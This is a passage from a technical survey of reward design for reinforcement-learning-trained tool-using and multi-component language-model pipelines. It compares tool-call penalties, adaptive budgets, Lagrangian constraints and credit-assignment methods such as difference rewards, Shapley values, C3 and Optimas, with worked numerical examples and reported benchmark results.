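The gain from a tool depends on how well the model uses it, so a penalty that is harmless for a skilled model can stop one that is still learning to use the tool from improving. Suppose a direct answer is right half the time, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 0.5 and zooming in loses 0.15. Zooming in then raises the expected reward only if it improves accuracy by more than 0.15/1.5, or ten percentage points, to above 60%.

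| Approach | Accuracy | Expected reward without the price | Expected reward with the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Zoom in, early model | 55% | 0.325 | 0.175 |
| Zoom in, later model | 75% | 0.625 | 0.475 |

The early model often zooms in on the wrong part of the frame, so zooming raises accuracy by only five points. Without a penalty, that gain is enough for training to reinforce zooming, and the model gets the practice it needs. The penalty makes zooming earn less than a direct answer, so training makes it rarer. Once the model zooms in during only 1% of runs, more than nine in ten GRPO groups of eight include no zooming. The model may then never reach the 75% accuracy at which zooming would clearly be worth the penalty.

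In this example, the designer could avoid the problem by training without the penalty at first and adding it once the model zooms well. A penalty of 0.03, as in ActiveForager, would also be low enough to use from the start, since the early model would still get 0.295 by zooming.

Real models can start out much worse at using tools than this one. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. The model solved 61.9% of them without tools but only 17.3% when prompted to use tools such as Python. After supervised training and GRPO, it solved 91.0% with tools. The supervised training matters because it gives the model some skill with tools before GRPO starts to compare the rewards for tool use and direct answers.

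*ToolSciVer* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar deficit in models that check scientific claims against tables, charts and figures. The models had tools for reading table rows and columns, extracting data from charts and enlarging part of an image. With prompting alone, the tools made four of five models less accurate on the SciVer test set. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter InternVL model fell from 67.4% to 60.0%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 76.4%, even though the reward penalized excess tool calls, so a poor start with tools does not always prevent a model from learning.

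In a pipeline, the value of a search also depends on the components that use its results. On HotpotQA, the untrained Llama model in MMOA-RAG scored slightly worse with retrieved documents than without them. If a designer penalized the rewriter for searches at that stage, even an excellent sub-question would not improve the answer enough to offset the penalty, because the generator could not yet use the retrieved documents. MMOA-RAG's supervised warm start reduces this risk by training the generator before the penalties begin.

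### Easy and hard questions under one price

A fixed penalty per search works if it reflects the resources a search uses and the model can tell which questions need a search. The second condition can easily fail. Suppose half the questions are easy, and the model gets 90% of them right without searching and 92% right with a search. The other half are hard, and it gets 10% right without searching and 40% right with a search. A correct answer adds 1 to the reward, and each search subtracts 0.2.

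A model that recognises hard questions searches only on those, because the 30-point gain in accuracy exceeds the penalty of 0.2, and it reaches 65% accuracy overall. A model that cannot tell hard questions from easy ones gains 16 points on average from searching, which is less than the penalty, so it learns never to search. Its accuracy is 50%, compared with 66% if it always searched. Halving the penalty to 0.1 makes it search on every question. Changing the penalty therefore only switches this model between searching too much and not searching at all.

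A fixed limit on the number of calls is cruder, because it ignores how many calls a question needs. A limit of four sub-questions penalises a fifth even when the fifth doubles the score, as in the earlier example. The remedies below therefore either estimate how much work each question needs or penalise mistakes instead of the number of calls.

### Charging for searches beyond a known minimum

Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, charge only for searches beyond the fewest that have already sufficed. For each training question, the program records n, the smallest number of searches in any past run with an F1 of at least 0.8. A well-formed run with m searches then receives

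R = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × exp[−0.75 × max(0, m − n)] if F1 is at least 0.8

R = 0.5 × F1 otherwise

If one search was enough before, a perfect answer gets a reward of 1 after one search, 0.74 after two and 0.61 after three. As with gating, extra searches don't lower the reward for an unsuccessful run, so the model can keep looking when a question is hard.

A lucky run can set n, the fewest searches recorded for a successful answer, too low. Suppose that on some question one search leads to a perfect answer 60% of the time and two searches do so 80% of the time, and that all other answers have an F1 of zero. While n is 2, the average reward is 0.80 for two searches and 0.60 for one. The first success with a single search lowers n to 1, which cuts the average reward for two searches to 0.59. Training then slightly favours the single search, although it is less accurate, and n can never rise back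 to 2.

LightSearcher also guides the model during training. Every five steps, a language model compares successful and unsuccessful runs and writes advice, which the program adds to the prompt with an example of a good run. Lan and colleagues tested this guidance and the penalty separately on 1,000 HotpotQA questions.

| Guidance | Charge for extra searches | F1 | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
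| No | No | 51.3 | 2.16 |
| No | Yes | 49.3 | 1.03 |
| Yes | No | 54.5 | 2.06 |
| Yes | Yes | 54.1 | 1.62 |

Without guidance, the search penalty reduced the model to about one search per question on a multi-hop test set and lowered F1 by 2 points. With guidance, the penalty lowered F1 by only 0.4 points and still removed about a fifth of the searches. All of the improvement in F1 came from the guidance. These results fit the idea that a penalty does less harm once a model has learned to search, although differences this small on one test set are only suggestive.

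Across four test sets, LightSearcher made 39.6% fewer searches than ReSearch, a rival trained without a search penalty, with similar overall accuracy. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four, it may have searched too little. It averaged 1.26 searches before wrong answers and 1.34 before correct ones, whereas on the other three sets it searched more before wrong answers. MuSiQue's questions combine several simpler ones, so one search will often not be enough. Lan and colleagues suggest that the set's difficulty led the model to stop searching too early.

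### Budgets that grow with the task

Where the training data include a worked solution, the designer can base the budget on its length. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, did this for models that carry out tasks in 20 live simulated services, including a bank, a calendar and an online shop. Their main reward measures how many of the required steps the model completes. This encourages extra calls, since each one is another chance to match a required step. If the reference solution uses g calls, the budget and the penalty are

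B = g + ⌈0.5g⌉

penalty = 0.5 × max(0, calls − B) / B

where the brackets mean rounding up. A four-call task has a budget of six calls. Eight calls exceed it by two, so the penalty is 0.17. It enters the total reward with a weight of 0.15, which leaves a deduction of only 0.025.

Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B without the penalty and with a flat budget that allows no spare calls. BFCL and τ²-bench use tasks that take several exchanges, and T-Eval tests skills such as planning separately.

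| Efficiency penalty | BFCL | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget with 50% spare calls | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Budget with no spare calls | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

On the first two tests, a budget with no spare calls was worse than no penalty. A model in an unfamiliar service may need to look up an account or list some files before it can act, and a tight budget penalizes those calls. The experiment therefore supports allowing some spare calls. But even the flat budget equals the number of calls in the reference solution, so it grows with the task, and the experiment does not test whether scaling the budget by complexity is better than using one budget for every task.

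The size of the effect is also uncertain. When Abdelaziz and colleagues generated the training data with a different language model, the BFCL score fell from 29.0 to 22.6, almost as much as it did with the flat budget. They report no call counts for these runs, so it is unclear how much exploration the flat budget suppressed.

The method needs a reference solution of sensible length, because a needlessly long one would give the model too large a budget. Question-answering data often contain only the final answer. Where the data set gives the number of facts a question requires, a designer could use that number to set the budget instead.

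### Grading errors by severity

ToolSciVer includes a penalty for tool calls that go wrong, but not for valid ones. The size of the penalty depends on the kind of error and how often it occurs.

| Error | Deduction before weighting |
|---|---|
| First malformed call | 0.20 |
| Each further malformed call | 0.10 |
| First call that fails to run | 0.30 |
| Each further call that fails to run | 0.15 |
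| Any tool error in a run that also lacks a valid final answer | 0.40 |

The total penalty cannot exceed 1.5, and it is multiplied by 0.1 before being subtracted from the reward. A model that makes one malformed call, corrects it and finishes properly loses 0.02. A model that makes one malformed call and two failed calls, then ends without a valid answer, loses 0.105. Both deductions are small compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer, so a model early in training can try a tool without losing much reward.

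With the graded penalty, the expected deduction per call also falls as the model makes fewer errors, whereas a flat penalty per call stays the same. The graded penalty does not address valid but unnecessary calls, for which ToolSciVer has a separate term.

Zhou and colleagues found that the reward and the updates changed less abruptly during training with the graded penalties than with a coarser version. They give no accuracy figures for this comparison, so the effect on the final model is unknown.

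### Optimal tool-call rewards

ToolSciVer's penalty for unnecessary tool calls comes from OTC, which rewards correct answers that use as few calls as possible. Wang, Qian and colleagues introduced the method in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (2025). In their tests, it reduced tool calls by up to 68.3%, with accuracy they describe as comparable.

In ToolSciVer's version, n* is the smallest number of calls in any correct run within the GRPO group. The program multiplies the answer and format rewards of a run with m calls by

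sin[mπ / (m + n*)] if n* is above 0

cos[mπ / (2m + 5)] if n* is 0

If n* is 1, the multipliers for one, two and three calls are 1, 0.87 and 0.71. If n* is 0, the multipliers for zero, one and two calls are 1, 0.90 and 0.77. When no run in the group is correct, every multiplier is 1, so the model is not penalized for searching on questions it cannot yet answer.

*CARE-PO* (2026) objects that the minimum number of tool calls drifts as the model changes, because it comes from the model's own attempts. If every correct run makes three calls, three counts as optimal even if one would do. If the model guesses correctly without a tool in one run, the optimum becomes zero. *CARE-PO* adds that changing the balance between accuracy and tool calls requires retraining the model.

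Under GRPO, a lucky guess can also cause training to make other correct runs less probable, which Fang and Sun call sign reversal. Suppose eight runs are all correct, seven after one call each and one by guessing. The seven each keep 90% of their reward, but their advantage is −0.38, while the guess has an advantage of 2.65. The size of the penalty doesn't change these advantages, because normalisation cancels it.

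Fang and Sun's AdaTIR has two safeguards. It penalises tool calls only in correct runs, and only on questions that more than 20% of the group answered correctly. It also normalises the correctness and efficiency terms separately, and caps the efficiency term at slightly less than the correctness term, plus a small margin. If the whole group is correct, the correctness term is zero, so only the small margin is left to discourage extra calls.

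The table compares training with and without each penalty. The OTC figures are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the AdaTIR figures are for a 7-billion-parameter model. The LightSearcher scores are F1 scores, and the ToolSciVer call counts are averages over its two test sets.

| Method and test set | Score without → with the charge | Calls without → with the charge |
|---|---|---|
| OTC, AIME 2025 | 23.3 → 20.0 | 2.3 → 1.1 |
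| AdaTIR, AIME 2024 | 33.8 → 37.1 | 2.02 → 1.45 |
| AdaTIR, AIME 2025 | 27.1 → 27.3 | 2.01 → 1.57 |
| AdaTIR, AMC23 | 74.7 → 72.3 | 1.44 → 1.02 |
| AdaTIR, GSM8K | 91.0 → 92.8 | 0.83 → 0.02 |
| ToolSciVer, SciVer | 77.0 → 81.2 | 1.05 → 0.74 |
| ToolSciVer, MuSciClaims | 73.5 → 78.6 | 1.05 → 0.74 |
| LightSearcher, HotpotQA | 54.5 → 54.1 | 2.06 → 1.62 |

Making fewer calls did not consistently make answers worse. AdaTIR almost eliminated tool calls on the easy GSM8K problems but kept more than 70% of them on the three harder sets, as a difficulty-based penalty should. In ToolSciVer, the penalty improved accuracy by four to five points and halved the average response length. Some of the calls it removed were probably distractions, and shorter responses may have been less likely to reach the length limit.

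OTC's loss on AIME 2025 is one problem out of 30, which is weak evidence of harm by itself. Lan and colleagues also ran OTC on their four question-answering sets, where it searched less than LightSearcher but was less accurate. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) adds some support for basing the penalty on difficulty. Its method applies penalties mainly to easier questions and also encourages runs without tools. On nine test sets, it scored 7% to 10% higher than ordinary GRPO and made 18% to 25% fewer calls.

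Wang, Qian and colleagues also report tool productivity, which is accuracy divided by the average number of calls. This measure can hide the suppression of useful work. On AIME 2025, OTC's productivity rose from 10.1 to 18.2 even though its accuracy fell, because the number of calls fell faster. Papers therefore need to report accuracy and call counts separately, preferably with separate figures for easy and hard questions.

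Tool calls can fall for reasons other than a penalty. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model that works with images went from about 0.63 tool calls per example to between 0.10 and 0.12 during training. The paper attributes the drop to the model learning to call tools only when they raised its reward, which implicitly discouraged unnecessary calls.

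## Limits, constraints and individual credit as alternatives to penalties

A designer who uses a fixed penalty has to choose its size, and the tests of search and tool penalties show how easily a designer can get it wrong. The designer can avoid this choice by making the unwanted output impossible, letting training adjust the penalty until the behaviour meets a target, or rewarding each component for what it adds to the final score.

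### Restricting the selector's vocabulary

A restricted vocabulary works while the model is writing: at each step, the program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1. MMOA-RAG's selector has 12 permitted tokens: "Document", the numbers 0 to 9 and the comma. Suppose it would begin its list with "Document" 60% of the time, "The" 35% of the time and "3" 5% of the time. With the restriction, "Document" rises to 92% and "3" to 8%. The selector can no longer write a sentence, but it can still leave out a word or repeat a document.

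A stricter version would make the permitted words depend on the position. After "Document" the selector could write only a number it had not yet used, and after a number only a comma or the end of the list. A list of three documents takes eight words. The 12 permitted words can form about 430 million eight-word sequences, of which only 720 are valid lists. The stricter rule would allow only valid lists, so the selector would never incur its deduction of 1.

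A deduction makes a fault rarer but doesn't eliminate it, and training can discourage the fault only after sampling it. With a KL penalty of weight 0.2, a deduction of 1 cuts the odds of a repeated document to about 0.7% of their value in the supervised model, if the repetition doesn't change the final answer. A model that repeated a document in one list out of ten would, at best, still do so in about one out of 1,300. Blocking repeated documents outright prevents every repetition, both from the first training step and when the system is in use. It also works when every answer in a group is wrong, a case in which Sun and Kazakov's Freebase model had no reward for keeping its format.

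None of Chen and colleagues' main experiments compares the restricted vocabulary with an open one. The restriction also doesn't make a valid list useful. A selector that always wrote "Document0" would satisfy it, so the selector still has to learn from F1 which documents to keep.

### Ignoring the fifth sub-question

The program could run the rewriter's first four sub-questions and discard the rest. In the earlier example, a fifth sub-question doubled the expected F1 from 0.4 to 0.8. With this limit, the rewriter would earn 0.4 whether it wrote four sub-questions or five, because the fifth would never reach the retriever.

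The limit therefore guarantees at most four searches but does not reward the rewriter for stopping there. Unless the program ends the output after the fourth sub-question, the rewriter may continue to produce unused text. The limit does reward placing essential sub-questions among the first four. If the fifth sub-question is essential and the second is not, swapping them raises F1.

But a hard limit allows no exceptions. If a fifth search would raise F1 from 0.2 to 0.9, the rewriter still gains from making it with a deduction of 0.5, because its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Under the limit, F1 stays at 0.2. The rewriter can look up a fifth fact only by asking for two facts in one sub-question, which increases its reward whenever it raises F1 at all.

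Ignoring the excess also works only if the rest of the output is still usable. A reasoning model normally gives its answer last, so cutting off its output removes the answer. *DLER* (2025) describes a common version of this limit, in which any response over a set length earns zero. For a correct response, this is the same as deducting 1, and it carries all the risks of a large penalty.

### A price that adjusts to a target

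A constraint lets the designer choose how many searches the pipeline can afford on average, instead of how much F1 each search must add. If N is the number of sub-questions and B the budget, the problem is to

maximise E[F1] subject to E[N] ≤ B

The Lagrangian method turns this into a reward with an adjustable price, the multiplier λ. Training alternates between two updates. It first improves the policy on

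F1 − λ(N/B − 1)

and then changes the multiplier according to the average number of sub-questions N̄ in the batch:

λ ← max[0, λ + η(N̄/B − 1)]

where η is a step size. Suppose that B is 2, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0.10.

| Batch | Average sub-questions | Price of one more sub-question (λ/B) | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 0.050 | 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| Second | 1.6 | 0.075 | 0.15 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.13 |

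The first batch exceeds the budget, so the break-even gain for another sub-question rises from 0.050 to 0.075. The second batch stays within the budget, so the break-even gain falls to 0.065. Because the limit applies to the average, the rewriter can use five sub-questions on a hard question and one on an easy question. If the average stays below the budget, λ falls to zero and training optimizes F1 alone. Kimi K2.5's auxiliary weights also fell to zero, but through planned annealing rather than in response to a target.

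### Token budgets and violation rates

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, used this method to shorten mathematical reasoning. They found that a linear cost like the one above could drive a model towards extremely short answers, because whenever λ is above zero, every token saved earns more reward. Their version charges a response of L tokens only for its excess:

cost = max(0, L/B − 1)

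They also cap λ at B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the longest response allowed in training. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens then earns at least 0.5, so a short wrong answer can never earn more.

The table shows averages over four mathematics test sets for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model.

| Further training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
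|---|---|---|
| None | 51.06% | 5,176 |
| GRPO | 48.40% | 3,484 |
| Fixed length penalty | 47.19% | 3,277 |
| ThinkPrune, which shortens reasoning in stages | 49.71% | 2,819 |
| LACONIC | 50.28% | 2,462 |

LACONIC was more accurate than the fixed penalty and used fewer tokens, which is good evidence for an adjustable penalty weight, although the comparison included only one fixed weight. Ordinary GRPO also cut the length by a third, so the adjustable weight does not account for all of the saving. On a second model, LACONIC and GRPO were about equally accurate (44.63% and 44.53%), but LACONIC used 2,914 tokens and GRPO used 4,892.

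LACONIC's test answers averaged 2,462 tokens, above its budget of 2,000, and averaged 3,976 on the difficult AIME problems. The constraint applied to the training questions, where no response could exceed about 4,000 tokens, while the tests allowed 32,000. The theoretical guarantee is also weak at these settings. Liu, Zhao and colleagues prove that penalizing only the tokens over budget lowers expected reward by at most B/L_max, which here is about half the maximum reward, though they describe this bound as conservative.

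A constraint can also limit how often outputs break a rule. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) marks each output 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so the average is the violation rate. A designer could then let the rewriter exceed four sub-questions on up to, say, 5% of questions.

GRPO can disrupt this feedback because its normalisation can cancel the multiplier, just as it cancels a small fixed weight. If four rewriter outputs all lead to an F1 of 0 and one breaks the rule, that output has an advantage of −1.73 whether λ is 0.1 or 0.5. Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise each signal separately before applying the multipliers, as GDPO does with fixed weights. The rule-breaking output's advantage then goes from −0.17 to −0.87 as λ rises from 0.1 to 0.5. They tested this order in a simulated grid with lava tiles and a draining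 battery, with a target of 1% for each violation rate. Training was more stable than when the signals were combined first.

The designer still has to choose the limit, because no algorithm can decide the right balance between helpfulness and harmfulness. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) limited the harmfulness of a model trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The multiplier rose while the model exceeded the limit and then fell, as intended. Looser limits made the answers more helpful but also more harmful.

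A constraint also does not control how the model meets the target. In the brevity experiments by Li, Woo and colleagues, the Lagrangian method met its target with nine-token guesses. A model cannot learn from a constraint which questions need a search, either. With a budget of one search for every two questions in the earlier example, a model that could not tell easy questions from hard ones would do best by searching on half of all questions at random. Its accuracy would be 58%, compared with 65% for a model that searched only on the hard ones.

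### The difference reward

A limit or a constraint controls a behaviour that the designer has already identified as a problem. Individual credit instead tries to measure how much each component helped. The difference reward is the team's score minus the score it would have had without the component's contribution:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Here G is the team's score, z is everything the components did, z₋ᵢ is what the components other than i did, and cᵢ is a fixed default that replaces component i's action. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, call this the Wonderful Life Utility.

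In the successful Vermont run, the selector kept one article and F1 was 1. A natural default for the selector is to pass on all ten documents. If the generator had then answered "Yankee Conference", F1 would have been 0.4 and the selector's difference reward would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If it had instead answered correctly, from the documents or from memory, the difference reward would be zero.

Tumer and Wolpert judge an individual reward by two criteria. One is that the reward should be "factored", meaning that whenever a component changes its action, its own reward and the team's score move in the same direction. The difference reward always meets this criterion because the subtracted score does not depend on what the component did.

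The other criterion, learnability, is how much the reward changes when the component changes its own action, divided by how much the reward varies for other reasons. Suppose the F1 score without a good selection is 0.9 when the rewriter does well and 0.1 when it does badly, and a good selection always adds 0.1. With a good selection, the shared reward is then 1.0 or 0.2, so variation in the rewriter's performance hides most of the selector's effect. The difference reward is 0.1 in both cases.

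The shared reward is perfectly aligned but can be hard to learn from. A format penalty is easier to learn from because it depends only on the component's own output, so the other components add no noise. But it is not aligned with F1 when it discourages a fifth sub-question that would have raised the score. If the designer counts rule-breaking as a loss for the whole system, the team's score becomes F1 plus all the penalties, which is the function W from the earlier analysis. The selector's difference reward is then its effect on F1 plus its own penalty, if the default breaks no rule and the selector does not affect the other penalties. Judged against W, an individual penalty is both aligned and easy to learn from.

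The difference reward cannot replace such a penalty if the team's score is only F1, because a selector that lists the America East article twice still receives 0.6, the same as for a list without the duplicate.

Tumer and Wolpert tested individual rewards on a problem with 100 agents. Each agent decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set whose errors should cancel out. Agents trained on the shared reward struggled to learn. The best results came from subtracting from the shared score its average over the agent's possible actions, instead of the score for one default action. With 1,000 agents, this method beat a simple search by up to a factor of twenty, while the version with a fixed default gained no more from the extra devices than random choice did. A pipeline with three trained components has far less noise from other components' actions to remove.

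### Removing a component

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the difference reward to two language models. The thinker writes out its reasoning, and the solver reads it and answers. The thinker's credit is the team's score minus the solver's score when it works alone. Removing the solver would leave no answer to score, so the solver learns from a mixture of the team and solo scores.

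| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, individual credit | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, individual credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

The gains on MATH500 are consistent but small, and the results on AMC23 vary widely. Each figure comes from one training run, and assigning individual credit required extra computation to score the solver alone.

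Li, Tian and colleagues argue that subtracting the solo score discourages free-riding, because a redundant thinker earns zero instead of sharing the team's reward. But they also prove that the subtraction leaves the thinker's average update unchanged, because the solo score does not depend on what the thinker wrote. The benefit must therefore come from less noise, not from a different incentive. Unlike the influence measure in the study of lazy agents, this credit distinguishes helpful messages from harmful ones.

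### Shapley values

Removing one component at a time can give misleading totals. Suppose the Vermont run needs both the rewriter and the selector to reach an F1 of 1 and scores 0.4 if either or both are missing. Each has a difference reward of 0.6, for a total of 1.2, although together they added only 0.6. The total is too low when two sub-questions each retrieve the right article, because removing either one changes nothing and both receive zero.

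The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids both problems by averaging a component's contribution over every possible combination of the others. For component i in a team of n,

φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

where C runs over all groups that do not include i and v is a group's score. In the first case above, the rewriter adds 0 when the selector is missing and 0.6 when it is present, so its share is 0.3. The selector's is the same, and the shares add up to the 0.6 gained. As *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) explains, Shapley shares always account for the team's whole value, and a component that never contributes gets nothing.

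Each added component doubles the number of combinations to test, from eight with three components to 1,024 with ten. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) described the use of Shapley values in training language-model teams as an open problem. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents a method called SHARP as a solution, but SHARP approximates the Shapley value by removing one worker at a time, so it can still give zero credit to two workers that found the same fact. SHARP's planner receives a share of the workers' average positive credit.

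With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP scored 50.76 on MuSiQue, compared with 47.00 for MATPO, a similar system with a shared reward. Over four test sets, SHARP averaged 32.56 and MATPO averaged 30.81. The share of workers that harmed the result fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. SHARP also rewards valid tool calls, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of individual credit.

### Replacing one message and running the rest again

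A program can replace a component's output with another that the component might have written, instead of removing the component. C3, the version in *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), saves the run up to a component's turn, samples several outputs from that component, and runs the rest of the pipeline several times from each one. An output's advantage is its average score minus the average for the alternatives.

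For the Vermont question, the rewriter might produce one version with a single sub-question and another with two. If four continuations of the first score 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, and four of the second score 1, 1, 1 and 0.4, the averages are 0.30 and 0.85, and the advantages are −0.55 and +0.55. Both versions start from the same question, and averaging over continuations removes some of the random variation from later components.

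The method is unbiased only if the saved text contains everything that affects the rest of the run. MMOA-RAG should meet this condition, since its retriever is fixed and its components communicate through text. A pipeline that uses a live search engine might not, because the search results could change between runs.

Chen, Sun and colleagues tested C3 on two agents, one that plans and one that solves mathematics problems. C3 ranked alternatives using four continuations of each, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 new continuations. Two rankings based on 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. For a critic trained on the same data, the correlation was only 0.29. Agents trained with C3 scored 82.8% on MATH500, averaged over five runs with answers limited to 512 tokens. They scored 74.5% when trained with a method that gives every message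 in a run the same credit, and 69.3% with MAPPO, the algorithm behind MMOA-RAG.

C3 can also reduce the amount of text generated during training. With two agents, sampling two plans with four solutions each takes ten messages, while eight separate runs take 16. In a setting with longer answers, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO. But a longer pipeline needs more continuations. With four alternatives and four continuations each, MMOA-RAG's three components would write 60 outputs per question, as many as in 20 ordinary runs.

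The credit may also be less reliable there. Chen, Sun and colleagues split the continuations in half and compared the two resulting rankings of the first agent's outputs. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.16 with three and 0.01 with ten, mainly because the first agent's alternatives differed little in their true value. These figures come from mathematics, and a rewriter's choice of sub-questions might matter more. Among the 84 works that Zhang surveyed, only C3 explicitly estimated counterfactual credit for individual messages.

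Like the difference reward, C3 cannot discourage a fault that leaves the final score unchanged. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by combining individual credit with separate rewards for cost and format. It trains an orchestrator by branching from a shared history and crediting each decision according to how often its branches succeed. Each decision also earns a reward for costing less than the alternatives and another for being well formed and executable. The system beat the strongest rivals on seven test sets by 0.7 to 3.8 points and was 1.16 to 1.59 times as efficient. However, the cost reward does not depend on success, so a low-cost decision can earn it even when the task fails.

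### Learned local rewards in Optimas

Running the rest of the pipeline for every alternative takes a lot of computation, so another option is to train a model to predict the result. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) learns a local reward for each component. It samples two outputs from the component, runs the later components several times from each, and labels the output with the higher average score as better. A language model then learns to give that output the higher local reward. For the Vermont question, it would learn to give the two sub-questions, which averaged 0.85, a higher reward than the single one, which averaged 0.30.

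A higher local reward is meant to indicate a higher expected final score. Optimas can then improve each component separately, by reinforcement learning for a trainable model or by searching for a better prompt. Changing one component can make the other local rewards inaccurate, so Optimas updates them with small batches of new comparisons.

On HotpotQA, Optimas reached an F1 of 50.48, compared with 33.80 for the unoptimised system and 44.90 for DSPy, which optimises prompts. Both methods used the equivalent of about 2,000 full runs of the system. Optimas improved all five systems in the study, but on medical questions it beat the best rival by only 1.2 percentage points.

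One local reward learned to favour short outputs, and the optimised prompt then explicitly limited their length. MMOA-RAG's length penalty has a similar purpose, but here nobody had to choose a limit or a deduction. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues attribute the preference for short outputs to F1, so a local reward can also pick up F1's flaws.

Optimas is guaranteed only to reach a point where no single component can improve the score by changing alone, so it can miss improvements that require two components to change together. Its learned rewards ranked 78.0% of output pairs correctly on average and 72.4% on HotpotQA. This is far better than the 49.5% average for GPT-4o as a judge, but it leaves enough errors for a component to exploit. Optimas therefore accepts a change only if it also raises the real score on a small validation set.
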